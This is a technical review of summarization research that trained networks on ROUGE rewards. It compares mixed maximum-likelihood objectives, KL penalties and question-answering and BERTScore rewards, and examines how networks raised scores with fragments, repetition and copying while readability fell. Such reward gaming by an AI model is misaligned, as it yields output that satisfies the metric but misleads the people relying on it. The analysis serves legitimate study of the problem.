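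The arithmetic for one article, which Paulus and colleagues chose as an illustration, can show that a broken ending can earn a higher score, but not how often the RL network's endings did. To find out, one could delete the trailing fragments from all of the network's test summaries and score them again with both versions of ROUGE-L. If the scores fell only under the pooled version, the full stops would be the likely reason the fragments had raised them. If the scores rose under both, the reward itself would be a poor explanation for the broken endings, and the training method or the decoding rule would be a better one. Paulus and colleagues report no such comparison.

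## Mixing ROUGE with maximum likelihood to keep summaries readable

Paulus and colleagues kept ROUGE-L as the reward and dealt with the broken sentences by putting the maximum-likelihood loss back into the objective. Their third network started from the same ML weights as the RL network and trained on a weighted sum:

L_mixed = γ · L_rl + (1 − γ) · L_ml

With γ = 1 this is training on ROUGE alone, and with γ = 0 it is ordinary ML training.

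Paulus and colleagues argued that a network can raise its ROUGE score without writing more readable or relevant summaries, and that a language model captures readability better than ROUGE does. A good language model assigns "Lewis Hamilton has." a low probability, because a full stop rarely follows "has". Since L_ml trains the network as a language model, they expected it to help the reward training produce more natural summaries.

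This effect is indirect, because L_ml depends only on the reference summary. L_ml does not penalize the network for writing "Lewis Hamilton has." in its own summary. It raises the probability of whatever follows "has" in human-written text, which lowers the probability of a full stop. The network uses the same weights to write its own summaries, so a full stop should become less likely there too. This should work well as long as the network's text resembles a human-written summary, and less well once a summary has started to break down.

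### Earlier mixtures

Ranzato and colleagues had combined the two kinds of training on a schedule in 2015. They first trained their headline generator with ML alone for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. For the next five epochs, they used the ROUGE-2 reward for the last two words of each headline and ML for the rest. Every five epochs, they extended the reward to two more words, until it covered the whole headline. For a 15-word headline, this takes eight stages, or 40 epochs after the first 20.

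The gradual schedule was meant to make reinforcement learning work at all, and a mixed loss without it was not enough to start training from a random initialization. The schedule ends with the reward as the only objective, so it does not provide lasting protection for readability.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a mixture much closer to the Salesforce one. Google's researchers trained a translation network by ML until it stopped improving, then maximized the expected reward plus 0.017 times the log-probability of the reference translation. They said they added the extra term to stabilize training. Their reward, GLEU, counts matching sequences of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall. GLEU limits length more strictly than F1 does. Once a translation is as long as its reference, an extra sequence raises GLEU on average only if its chance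 of matching exceeds the current score, whereas it raises F1 if that chance exceeds half the current score.

On English to French, the reward training raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16 for an ensemble of eight networks. Human raters scored 500 examples from 0 to 6 and gave the ensemble 4.46 before the reward training and 4.44 after. The researchers suggested three possible explanations: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU was too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU does not match perceived quality. They left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's own production data. They reported no results for a network trained on the reward alone, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the maximum-likelihood term prevented any damage.

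### The meaning of γ = 0.9984

Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984, which leaves a weight of 0.0016 for L_ml. They describe γ as a scaling factor for the difference in magnitude between the two losses. L_rl is multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is small, while L_ml has no such factor, so L_ml can still affect training even though its weight is 624 times smaller.

The paper does not state the scale of its rewards. If they run from 0 to 1 and the sampled summary scores 0.05 higher than the greedy one, the training step raises the log-probability of the sampled summary with a weight of 0.9984 × 0.05, or about 0.050, and that of the reference with a weight of 0.0016. The ratio is then 31 to 1. If the sampled summary is ahead by only 0.16 ROUGE points on the usual 0-to-100 scale, the weights are equal, and if the two summaries tie, only the ML term remains. If rewards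 run from 0 to 100 instead, the same 0.05 gap becomes 5, and the ratio is 3,120 to 1.

Google's reward ranged from 0 to 1. If Salesforce's did too, Google gave its maximum-likelihood term about ten times as much weight, relative to the reward, as Salesforce did.

Even when outweighed 31 to 1, the ML term can have a large effect, because it pushes in the same direction at every step. The RL term depends on a single sampled summary and changes sign when that summary scores lower than the greedy one. If some feature of the writing doesn't affect ROUGE, and the RL term pushes it up or down at random with a weight of 0.05, then after n summaries the random pushes add up to about 0.05 · √n, while the ML pushes add up to 0.0016 · n. The ML total overtakes the random one after about 1,000 summaries, or 20 training steps at 50 articles per step. One pass through the data takes more than 5,700 steps.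 The calculation assumes the pushes are equal in size apart from their weights, which is only roughly true.

It is harder for the ML term to correct a fault that ROUGE rewards. Suppose that after a complete sentence the network can either stop or add a stray word, and that human-written summaries always stop there. Let p be the probability of the stray word and Δ the amount by which it raises the expected reward. On average, the RL term raises the stray word's raw score by p(1 − p)Δ, and the ML term lowers it by 0.0016 · p. The two balance when the probability of stopping is

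1 − p = 0.0016 / Δ

If the stray word adds 0.16 ROUGE points or less, the network learns to stop. If it adds a full point, the network stops only 16% of the time. In this simplified case, the ML term removes faults that add little or nothing to the ROUGE score, but not those that raise it substantially.

Later researchers disagreed about how to interpret the high γ. Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, also attributed it to the different scales of the losses. They reused 0.9984 for CNN/Daily Mail and tuned γ to 0.998 on Gigaword, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries.

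Scialom and colleagues instead link the high γ to ROUGE's shortcomings, and say that a more sensible reward leads to a lower value. Their reasoning is hard to follow, because a higher γ gives ROUGE more influence. Scale could also explain their lower γ. Their learned reward adds ROUGE-L to two question-answering scores, with coefficients that total 3.8. It therefore probably varies more between summaries than ROUGE-L alone, and a lower γ would give the same balance between the reward and maximum likelihood.

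### Scores and ratings of the mixed network

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ML+RL | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the mixed network scored 1.29 points lower than the RL network on ROUGE-1 but 2.86 points higher on readability. It lost more on ROUGE-L, the reward, keeping only 39% of the RL network's gain over ML, compared with 55% on ROUGE-1 and the whole gain on ROUGE-2. It was therefore worse than the RL network at matching single words and words in the right order with gaps between them, but just as good at matching word pairs. One would expect this pattern if part of the RL network's score came from disconnected words, though the averages alone can't prove it.

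The mixed network's summary of the Jenson Button article has four complete sentences and no fragments, while the ML summary has one fragment, "The Briton." But two of the mixed network's sentences are nonsense. One says Button was "his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", and the other, which also appears in the ML summary, begins "He quizzed after Nico Rosberg accused Lewis Hamilton". Training on L_ml makes each word likely given the words before it, which helps prevent a full stop after "has" but does little to ensure that a sentence is true.

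Paulus and colleagues concluded that the model trained on the mixed objective had the highest ratings, "hence solving the readability issues of the RL model". This is fair as a comparison with the RL model. If scores vary between articles with a standard deviation of 2, the readability gap of 2.86 is ten times its standard error, and the relevance gap of 1.13 is four times its standard error.

The gains over ML, 0.28 for readability and 0.31 for relevance, are much less certain, because each is only about one standard error under the same assumption. Raters saw the summaries of an article side by side, so a proper test would use the difference between the two scores for each article, which may vary less than the scores themselves. The readability gain would be at least two standard errors if those differences had a standard deviation of 1.4 or less. Paulus and colleagues did not publish that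 standard deviation, so the mix may have improved readability slightly or left it unchanged. It is safer to say that the mix raised ROUGE-1 by 1.57 points over ML without making the summaries noticeably worse, which is similar to Google's result for translation.

It is also unclear why the mix worked. The language-model explanation is plausible, but the ML term may have just kept the network closer to its starting point. The mixed network's ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores lie between those of the other two networks, and stopping the RL training early might have produced a similar compromise. Separating these explanations would require ratings for several values of γ and for the RL network at several stages of training. Paulus and colleagues report ratings for one γ and one stage. They also used trigram blocking to decode every summary. When Li and colleagues later used the same γ without trigram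 blocking, their mixed network produced highly repetitive summaries.

### From remedy to standard practice

Researchers soon included the ML term routinely. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used it in all their reinforcement learning runs to ensure readability. They cited the Salesforce and Google papers, although Google's stated reason was stability. They label these runs "RL" and list the Salesforce mixed network's 39.87 under the same label, so readers can easily mistake a mixed network for one trained on ROUGE alone. Scialom and colleagues also used the mix throughout.

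This was sensible for researchers who wanted to compare rewards, since a known risk of unreadable output would have made the comparison harder. But neither group reported a network trained on ROUGE alone, so their papers add no evidence that the ML term was necessary. In his 2021 survey of the field, Cao cited the Salesforce ratings to support the mix but did not discuss their uncertainty.

Li and colleagues also trained a network on ROUGE alone. On Gigaword, it scored 42.73 on ROUGE-L, and the mixed network scored 42.72. They also computed BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by the similarity of their vectors in BERT, so a synonym can count as a near match. BERTScore was 65.78 after ML training, 61.46 after training on ROUGE alone and 66.50 with the mix. On these short summaries, adding the ML term to ROUGE training lowered ROUGE-L by only 0.01 and raised BERTScore by 5.04.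 The published scores for the network trained on ROUGE alone are all automatic. Human raters saw summaries from the mixed network but none from that one.

Li and colleagues also object that the ML term brings back exposure bias, because it again trains the network to continue human-written text. This effect is probably small when the ML term has a weight of about 0.002, since the network also trains on its own summaries at every step. In Li and colleagues' experiments with BERTScore as the reward, adding the ML term lowered BERTScore on Gigaword only from 67.06 to 67.02.

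### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Later training of language models on human preferences used a different safeguard. Cao describes a 2020 system by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer and used its output as the reward. From this reward they subtracted a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

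Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the network in training gives to summary y of text x, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model (the network before reinforcement learning) gives to the same summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two probabilities are equal, and 4.6β if reinforcement learning has made the summary 100 times more probable. It is usually called a KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the network's own summaries, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

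Like the ML term, the KL penalty limits how far training on a reward can move a network away from fluent text. But the KL penalty is computed on the summary the network has just written. If that summary contains "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and the supervised model gives this text a low probability, the penalty lowers the reward for that summary. The ML term can discourage such output only indirectly, through what the network learns from the reference summary.

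This can matter a lot when the network chooses between stopping and adding a stray word. With a KL penalty, the optimal network multiplies the supervised model's odds of adding the word by e^(Δ/β). Suppose the supervised model adds the word once in 1,000 cases, adding it raises ROUGE by a full point (Δ = 0.01), and β is also 0.01. The odds rise 2.7-fold, so the network adds the word in fewer than 3 of 1,000 cases. With the Salesforce mix, it would add the word 84% of the time, however rare the word had been after ML training. The KL penalty's advantage depends on β, whose value here is invented. With β = 0.001, the network would add the word in about 96% of cases.

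The two methods also pull the network towards different targets. L_ml pulls it towards human-written summaries and so can keep correcting mistakes left from the first stage of training, while the KL penalty pulls it back towards the supervised model, including its mistakes. If that model often wrote "He quizzed after", the penalty would not discourage the phrase. The references don't appear in the penalty's formula, although Cao writes that it stops the network from deviating too much from them.

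The KL penalty needs no reference summary, so it works on any article, but it requires running a second network. It also allows more paraphrase than L_ml, which trains the network as if the one reference in the dataset were the only correct summary. Under the KL penalty, the network can use any wording to which the supervised model already assigns high probability.

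## Two repeats from 2019: unreadable and repetitive output

In 2019 two other groups trained summarizers on ROUGE-L and had people judge the summaries. Scialom and colleagues raised ROUGE more than the Salesforce team had, but readers rated their summaries 2.14 out of 10 for readability. Li and colleagues kept the maximum-likelihood loss in the objective but left out trigram blocking, and two thirds of the five-word sequences in their summaries were repeats. Both results agree with the 2017 experiment, but neither paper gives enough information to tell how much of the poor readability or repetition came from training on ROUGE.

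### A larger gain and a larger loss

Scialom and colleagues built on the network in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (Gehrmann, Deng and Rush, 2018), where a separate classifier limits what the copy mechanism can select. They trained a small version by maximum likelihood on the plain-text CNN/Daily Mail data, then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
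|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Human reference | – | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The reward raised ROUGE-1 by 3.38 points and ROUGE-L by 4.16, but lowered ROUGE-2 by 1.48. These differences are more reliable than comparisons with other papers. The ML network's ROUGE-1 of 42.24 is higher than the 41.22 that Gehrmann and colleagues reported for their larger network, and Scialom and colleagues don't explain why.

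Three English speakers read summaries of 50 test articles and answered the same two questions as the raters in 2017. They gave the ML network a readability score of 7.07, close to the 6.76 that the Salesforce ML network had received, so the two groups of raters seem to have used the scale in a similar way. But the ROUGE-trained network scored two points below the Salesforce network trained on ROUGE alone, which had received 4.18.

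If the standard deviation of scores between articles is 2, the readability gap of 4.93 is 12 times its standard error, and the relevance gap of 0.34 is smaller than its standard error. Scialom and colleagues report both gaps as significant at p < 0.001, so either their ratings varied much less than this or their test treated the three readers' scores as separate samples.

Readers' relevance ratings fell only slightly, to 5.48, which is odd because Scialom and colleagues had suggested that an unreadable summary conveys very little information. One possible reason for the small drop is that the summaries often began reasonably and then quickly became meaningless, so a reader could get the main point from the opening and still find the whole text very badly written. The Salesforce summaries had also broken down towards the end.

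### Rewarding answers to questions

Scialom and colleagues wanted to replace most of the ROUGE reward with a test of content. They take a sentence from the article and blank out a named entity to make a question. For example, "Lewis Hamilton won in Bahrain" would become "____ won in Bahrain", with the answer "Lewis Hamilton". A question-answering program based on BERT then looks for the answer in the summary alone. One score measures the overlap between the program's answer and the correct one, and another is the probability the program assigns to the correct answer.

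Neither score needs a reference summary. The program learned from ordinary prose, so it should have more trouble finding answers in broken sentences, and the scores should therefore partly reflect readability. When the reward was ROUGE-L alone, the overlap score fell from 14.91 to 13.64 and the probability score fell from 40.12 to 37.90.

The new rewards combined ROUGE-L with these two scores. One version weighted all three equally. For the other, Scialom and colleagues fitted the weights to the 2017 human ratings by regression, which gave 0.86 for ROUGE-L, 2.27 for the answer's probability and 0.64 for the overlap.

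| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ML) | 42.24 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Equal mix | 43.36 | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Learned mix | 42.71 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The learned mix raised relevance by 0.39 over ML and left readability almost unchanged. Because the question-answering scores need no reference summaries, Scialom and colleagues could also train on articles that had none. When half the training data came from the test articles, without their reference summaries, relevance rose to 6.80 and readability was 6.89.

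The equal mix gave ROUGE-L a third of the total weight, while the learned mix gave it 23%. Readers rated the equal mix about a point lower for readability, which Scialom and colleagues attribute to its larger share of ROUGE-L. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the weights of the other two scores changed as well. The formula fitted to the human ratings does not reflect the difference in readability. It gives 136.43 for the equal mix and 136.40 for the learned one when applied to the two networks' average scores.

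In his doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Scialom, 2022), the first author wrote that this question-answering metric was a better reward than ROUGE but did not agree significantly better with human judgements. Whether it was the better reward depends on how the ROUGE network was trained.

### The missing weight

Scialom and colleagues say they used the mixed objective in all their reinforcement learning runs. If so, the network that got 2.14 for readability had the same kind of safeguard as the Salesforce mixed network, which got 7.04. They give γ, the weight on the reward, as 0.5 for the two question-answering mixes, but they don't give it for the ROUGE run. They say only that they used ROUGE-L "consistently with" Paulus and colleagues, who had trained one network with γ = 0.9984 and another with γ = 1. The thesis also describes the experiment but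 doesn't give the value.

The 2019 scores look most like the result of training on ROUGE alone (γ = 1). ROUGE-L rose by 4.16 points and ROUGE-1 by 3.38. In the Salesforce experiment, training on ROUGE alone raised them by 3.59 and 2.86, while the mixed objective raised them by only 1.41 and 1.57. Scialom and colleagues also suggest that the network may have lost what its language model had learned from the maximum-likelihood loss, as one would expect if that loss were absent. But they say that every run used the mixed objective, which contradicts this reading.

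They may have used 0.9984 and still got a different balance. OpenNMT's *Summarization CNN/DM*, the public recipe for the software they used, includes an option that divides the loss on each summary by its number of words. They don't say whether they used it. If they applied it to the maximum-likelihood loss but summed the reinforcement learning loss over all the words, as in their formula, the maximum-likelihood term for a 60-word summary would be 60 times weaker. If a sampled summary then beat the greedy one by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward term would outweigh the maximum-likelihood term by about 1,900 to 1 instead of 31 to 1, which is close to training on ROUGE alone.

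A γ of 0.5 is the hardest value to reconcile with the result. With the same lead of 0.05, the maximum-likelihood term would be 20 times as strong as the reward term, and it is hard to see how a network trained this way could change so much. If the rewards ran from 0 to 100, the reward term would be five times as strong as the maximum-likelihood term, which is still much less than 31 to 1.

The missing value also affects the comparison between rewards. If the ROUGE run used 0.9984, the question-answering runs differed from it both in their reward and in the weight of their maximum-likelihood loss, which was 624 times as large relative to the reward. The added weight could then have done as much as the new reward to make the summaries readable. Scialom and colleagues conclude that their reward removes the need for the maximum-likelihood loss to keep summaries readable, but with γ = 0.5 that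 loss was a large part of the objective. They report that the question-answering rewards performed worse with γ = 0.9984, but they give no scores. Those scores, together with ratings for a ROUGE network at γ = 0.5, would separate the two effects.

### Differences in the network and in decoding

The networks also differed in ways that could affect repetition and broken endings. The Salesforce network had two attention features to reduce repetition, and Scialom and colleagues describe neither. If their network lacked them, the summaries it sampled during training may have gone wrong more easily, and training would then have favored whichever of two bad texts scored higher.

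Decoding rules can matter as much as the reward. Gehrmann and colleagues didn't simply choose the most probable summary. They divided its log-probability by a length term,

lp = ((5 + number of words) / 6)^α

which favours longer summaries. With α = 0.9, a 40-word summary with a log-probability of −40 gets −6.5, while a 60-word summary with a log-probability of −55 gets −6.4 and wins, although it is far less probable. They also penalized summaries that had drawn too much attention to the same article word, and they used trigram blocking. Their ordinary ML network scored 36.25 on ROUGE-1, and a version with their coverage penalty at decoding time scored 39.12. The gain of 2.87 points is almost exactly what Paulus and colleagues had gained by training on ROUGE.

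The OpenNMT recipe uses all three rules and a minimum length of 35 tokens. Scialom and colleagues don't say which of these settings they kept. If they dropped trigram blocking, their readers would have seen any repetition of the kind that blocking kept from the Salesforce raters. If they kept the length rule, the decoder would have preferred long summaries, which could have made the output look worse if the network's writing deteriorated as it went on.

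Any of these differences, or several together, could explain why readability fell so much further than in 2017. The raters also differed, but that is unlikely to account for a score of 2.14 when the same raters gave the ML network 7.07. The experiment shows that a network with very high ROUGE scores can produce almost unreadable summaries. Whether the mixed objective failed to prevent this is unclear, because nobody outside the group can tell how much maximum likelihood was in the mix.

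### How trigram blocking hides repetition

Paulus and colleagues introduced trigram blocking after noticing that reference summaries almost never repeat a three-word sequence. During beam search, the program sets a word's probability to zero if that word would complete a three-word sequence already in the summary.

Suppose a network has written "the council approved a budget. The council" and its most probable next word is "approved". Writing it would repeat "the council approved", so the network has to use another word. It might write "backed a budget", which repeats the content in different words, or end the sentence after "council" and leave a fragment.

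The rule prevents a summary from containing the same three words in a row twice, but it doesn't change the network. A network that would otherwise repeat one sentence until it reached the length limit still has that tendency. Its summaries can't repeat a five-word sequence either, because that would also repeat the three-word sequences inside it. A count of repeated five-word sequences would therefore be zero for every network that uses the rule, regardless of quality.

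Paulus and colleagues describe trigram blocking as a rule used during testing, so the summaries that earned rewards during training could presumably repeat themselves. Li and colleagues turned the rule off to see what the training itself produced.

### BERTScore as a reward

Li and colleagues proposed replacing ROUGE with BERTScore. BERT turns each word of the summary and the reference into a vector that depends on the words around it. BERTScore matches each reference word to the most similar summary word and averages these similarities to get recall. To get precision, it matches each summary word to the most similar reference word and averages again. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

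Suppose the reference is "shares fall" and the summary is "stocks drop sharply". If the similarity is 0.9 between "stocks" and "shares", 0.8 between "drop" and "fall", and 0.5 between "sharply" and its best match, then recall is 0.85, precision is 0.73 and BERTScore is 0.79, while ROUGE-1 is zero.

One of their real examples is a headline about the Bombay stock exchange. The reference uses the verb "falls" for the index. The network trained with ROUGE produced "sensitive index down on bombay stock exchange", and the network trained with BERTScore produced the same headline with "drops" instead of "down". The verb makes the headline grammatical and raises BERTScore from 70.03 to 73.92, but both versions have a ROUGE-L score of 45.62.

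They trained several networks on CNN/Daily Mail, all starting from the same kind of maximum-likelihood (ML) network with a copy mechanism. They used Salesforce's γ = 0.9984 for the objectives that mixed in ML, and equal weights for the mix of the two rewards.

| Training | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Repeated five-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML | 62.77 | 29.46 | not reported |
| ROUGE | 60.11 | 33.89 | not reported |
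| ROUGE + ML | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.82% |
| BERTScore + ROUGE | 65.01 | 33.61 | 50.41% |
| BERTScore + ML | 66.64 | 31.28 | 25.98% |
| BERTScore | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22.03% |

The ROUGE-L scores are lower than in other papers because Li and colleagues joined the sentences of each summary before scoring.

At a rate of 66.82%, about 64 of the 96 five-word sequences in a 100-word summary repeat an earlier one, which is like writing a 32-word passage about three times. The networks trained on BERTScore repeated themselves much less, but 22% is still high for a text that should hardly repeat anything.

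Adding ML to the ROUGE reward (γ = 0.9984) recovered less than half of the BERTScore that the network had lost, so the mixed network still scored lower than ML alone. The same kind of mix had scored higher than ML on Gigaword, but Gigaword's summaries are one sentence long, and the longer summaries here leave more room for errors.

The networks trained on BERTScore were rewarded for high BERTScores, so their high scores are weak evidence that their summaries were better. As an independent check, Li and colleagues sampled 500 items and showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of summaries without the reference. One summary in each pair came from the network trained on ROUGE and ML. The workers chose the more relevant summary and the more fluent one, or called it a tie.

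| CNN/Daily Mail, against ROUGE + ML | Win | Lose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, BERTScore | 54.0% | 31.7% | 14.3% |
| Fluency, BERTScore + ML | 55.8% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| Relevance, BERTScore | 48.7% | 38.5% | 12.8% |
| Relevance, BERTScore + ML | 51.1% | 34.1% | 14.8% |

If there was one judgement for each of 500 items, the fluency result for BERTScore alone is more than five standard errors from an even split, and the relevance result is 2.4 away. Readers clearly preferred the BERTScore network's writing. Surprisingly, almost a third of the judgements still favoured the ROUGE network's fluency, even though its output was so repetitive. Perhaps a minority of its summaries contained most of the repetition, or the workers judged the opening and skimmed the rest.

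These results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't ruin the writing with every reward. Readers preferred the network trained on BERTScore alone, which had no maximum-likelihood loss in the second stage to protect its writing, to a ROUGE network that had one. The BERTScore network's ROUGE-L score was also 1.5 points higher than the ML network's.

### The missing repetition rate

Li and colleagues write that ROUGE's exact matching "inevitably" makes the output repetitive and incoherent. Their repetition rates can't support this, because they report none for the ML network. That network had a copy mechanism, and they mention no penalty for attending to the same words twice. Networks of this kind repeated themselves before anyone trained them on ROUGE. If the ML network's rate was already 66%, the ROUGE reward did not increase repetition, and the BERTScore reward removed two thirds of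 it. If the rate was 20%, the ROUGE reward caused most of the repetition. The human comparison also left out the ML network.

Their figures for Gigaword, where the summaries are short, make a simple explanation less likely. They counted repeated single words on this dataset, and the rate was 11.57% for the network trained on ROUGE and ML but 20.15% for the one trained on BERTScore and ML. Training on BERTScore alone gave the lowest rate, 7.20%, so dropping ML from that objective cut the rate by almost two thirds.

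The usual ROUGE formula does not reward exact repetition either, because a word can match only as many times as it appears in the reference. A 50-word summary that matches 30 words of a 50-word reference has a ROUGE-1 score of 60.0. Adding ten repeated words that produce no new matches lowers the score to 54.5.

But the penalty is weak when scores are low. At a ROUGE-L score of 33, extra words raise the score if more than 16.5% of them match the reference. A network could repeat five words, add one new word that matches in the right order, and score slightly higher.

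Li and colleagues may also have used a scorer without even this penalty. In one of their Gigaword examples, a headline that ends "vote yes to euro" and another that ends "vote yes to euro euro" both have a ROUGE-L score of 93.47. A third, with the extra word "adopting", has 88.89. So adding a new word that didn't match lowered the score, but repeating a word had no effect. With the usual F1, the second "euro" would have lowered the score by about four points. A program that counts only different words when it measures length would produce this pattern. The repeated word did lower the BERTScore, from 96.63 to 95.05.

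If the same program supplied the ROUGE reward, a network could repeat a whole sentence without lowering its reward, and only the small maximum-likelihood term would discourage it. Part of the difference between 66.82% and 22.03% would then come from how that program counts words rather than from ROUGE itself. This explanation rests on a single printed example, and the paper doesn't describe the scorer in enough detail to check it.

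### A comparison with maximum likelihood alone

Le, Cerisara and Gardent (2019), in *Quality of syntactic implication of RL-based sentence summarization*, compared a network trained with ROUGE and ML to one trained with ML alone. They used Gigaword, where the summaries are headlines of about eight words. Three annotators rated 50 samples from 0 to 5 without knowing which network had written each summary.

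| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Relevance | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML | 27.57 | 10.29 | 26.02 | 2.13 | 2.47 |
| ROUGE + ML | 29.94 | 11.64 | 28.54 | 3.23 | 4.26 |

Here the ROUGE reward came with much better grammar. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than 0.2 points either way, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the ratings. For an article about the telecommunications company Ericsson, the ML network produced "ericsson to sell its its to sell its", while the network with the ROUGE reward produced "ericsson reaches basic agreement to sell relay production".

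Le and colleagues measure repetition by counting the words in a summary that repeat an earlier word, adding one, and dividing by the same number for the reference. The ML headline has eight words but only four different ones, so its count is four. The reference repeats one word, so the ML headline's ratio is (1 + 4) / (1 + 1) = 2.5. The other headline repeats none, so its ratio is (1 + 0) / (1 + 1) = 0.5. They plot this measure by length for all their networks but don't give the averages.

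The result shows that a ROUGE reward doesn't always make summaries more repetitive or less grammatical, though it is weak evidence about long summaries. The ML network was weak, scoring more than nine ROUGE-1 points below the best system listed in the paper, and it made many obvious mistakes that the reward could remove. ROUGE also penalizes extra words more when texts are short. One useless extra word lowers ROUGE-1 by 6% of its value if the summary and the reference both have eight words, but by less than 1% if both have 60.

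Le and colleagues also had to limit the reward's weight. They increased it gradually during training and stopped at 0.82. In a run where it rose to 1, the network lost what it had learned and its output degenerated. So even on headlines, where the reward helped most, their network needed some maximum likelihood training.

### ROUGE-2 as a warning sign

In the experiment by Scialom and colleagues, the fall in ROUGE-2 could have revealed a problem before anyone read a summary. If the summary and the reference each have 60 words, the reported averages correspond to about 25 matching words and 10.5 matching pairs of adjacent words before the reward training, and about 27 and 9.6 after it. The network used more of the reference's words but kept fewer of them together. Good paraphrasing can also break up pairs, but it probably would not add so many single-word matches at the same time.

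The other experiments partly fit this pattern. In Le and colleagues' experiment, grammar improved and ROUGE-2 rose along with ROUGE-1. In the Salesforce experiment, training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE-2 much less than ROUGE-1.

But ROUGE-2 rose for the unreadable Salesforce network, so a rise doesn't mean the writing is sound. The score also doesn't reflect smaller differences in readability. Of the networks Scialom and colleagues trained, the equal mix had the highest ROUGE-2 score, at 18.06, but readers rated its readability more than a point below that of ML. The sign would also be useless if ROUGE-2 were the reward, as it was in the Salesforce trial that produced overlong, cut-off summaries.

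## Copying from the article, and the rewards added against it

A ROUGE reward might also make a network copy more, since news highlights reuse many of the article's words. Readability ratings could miss this, because a copied sentence usually reads well. Researchers measure copying by the novel n-gram rate, the share of a summary's n-word sequences that do not occur in the article. In 2018, two groups published this rate for networks trained with and without a ROUGE reward. One found slightly less copying with the reward, and the other found more.

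### Copying without a ROUGE reward

See and colleagues' network copied heavily from the article, even though they trained it without any ROUGE reward. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) compared its summaries with the references.

| Share of novel sequences | See and colleagues | References |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.1% | 10.8% |
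| Two words | 2.2% | 47.5% |
| Three words | 6.0% | 68.2% |
| Four words | 9.7% | 78.2% |

See and colleagues found that the network copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the references. *StructSum* (2020) reports nearly the same three-word rate for this kind of network, 6.1%, but a whole-sentence copying rate of 51.7%. The whole-sentence figure may depend on how copying is counted.

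Few of the network's novel four-word sequences contain a new word, since at a rate of 0.1% a new word appears about once in every 18 summaries of 56 tokens. Most of the novelty must come from cuts. When the network drops a clause from a copied sentence, the words on either side of the cut become adjacent, which creates three new four-word sequences. A 56-token summary has 53 four-word sequences, so a novelty rate of 9.7% is about five new sequences, or fewer than two cuts.

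A higher rate of novel sequences can be worse than a low one. See and colleagues' plain network, which had no copy mechanism, produced more novel sequences, but many of them were placeholders for unknown words, miscopied words or inventions, such as the false claim that Nigeria's president would destabilize the economy.

### Why copying scores well

See and colleagues argue that ROUGE rewards safe choices such as keeping the article's phrasing. Highlight writers sometimes change the phrasing, but a network can't predict how. Suppose an article says "defeated", and the writer keeps the word 60% of the time, writes "beat" 20% of the time and uses something else otherwise. Even a network that estimated these odds exactly would get its best expected score by copying "defeated" every time, so it would copy more than people do. ROUGE-2 strengthens the incentive, because replacing one word can break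 two matching word pairs.

But the same odds favour copying even without a ROUGE reward. A network trained by maximum likelihood would learn to give "defeated" a probability of about 60%, and beam search would usually choose it. Training on ROUGE builds this preference into the network's probabilities, but the finished summaries may hardly change.

See and colleagues also scored their summaries with METEOR, which can give credit for word stems, synonyms and paraphrases as well as exact matches. Counting these inexact matches raised their best network's score from 17.32 to 18.72, and they suggest that such gains may be a sign of some abstraction. However, the lead-3 baseline, whose summaries are entirely copied, gained more, from 20.48 to 22.21. The gains therefore seem to reflect paraphrasing by the highlight writers, and provide little evidence of whether the network paraphrased.

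### Rewards for salience and entailment

Pasunuru and Bansal wanted a reward that reflected more than word overlap. They started from See and colleagues' design and trained with the mixed objective, first with ROUGE-L as the reward and then with two rewards of their own.

The first, ROUGESal, is ROUGE-L with each word weighted by how likely it is to be important, as estimated by a small network. Pasunuru and Bansal trained the network on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, by treating the words that answer a question as the important ones. Precision is the total weight of the matching words divided by the total weight of the summary, and recall is the same total divided by the total weight of the reference.

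Suppose the reference is "Button missed the race", and its words have weights of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The summaries "Button left the track" and "He missed the start" each match two words, so both score 50 on ordinary ROUGE-L. If "left" weighs 0.2, "track" and "start" 0.4 each and "he" 0.1, the first summary scores 60 on ROUGESal and the second scores 26, because the name has a much higher weight than the verb. The real weights were rough, as the predictor was only 16.87% accurate at identifying answers in SQuAD.

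Their ROUGE-L formula pools matches by sentence. The fragments in the Jenson Button summary raised its score under this version, so the new weights alone would not discourage such fragments if they contained important names.

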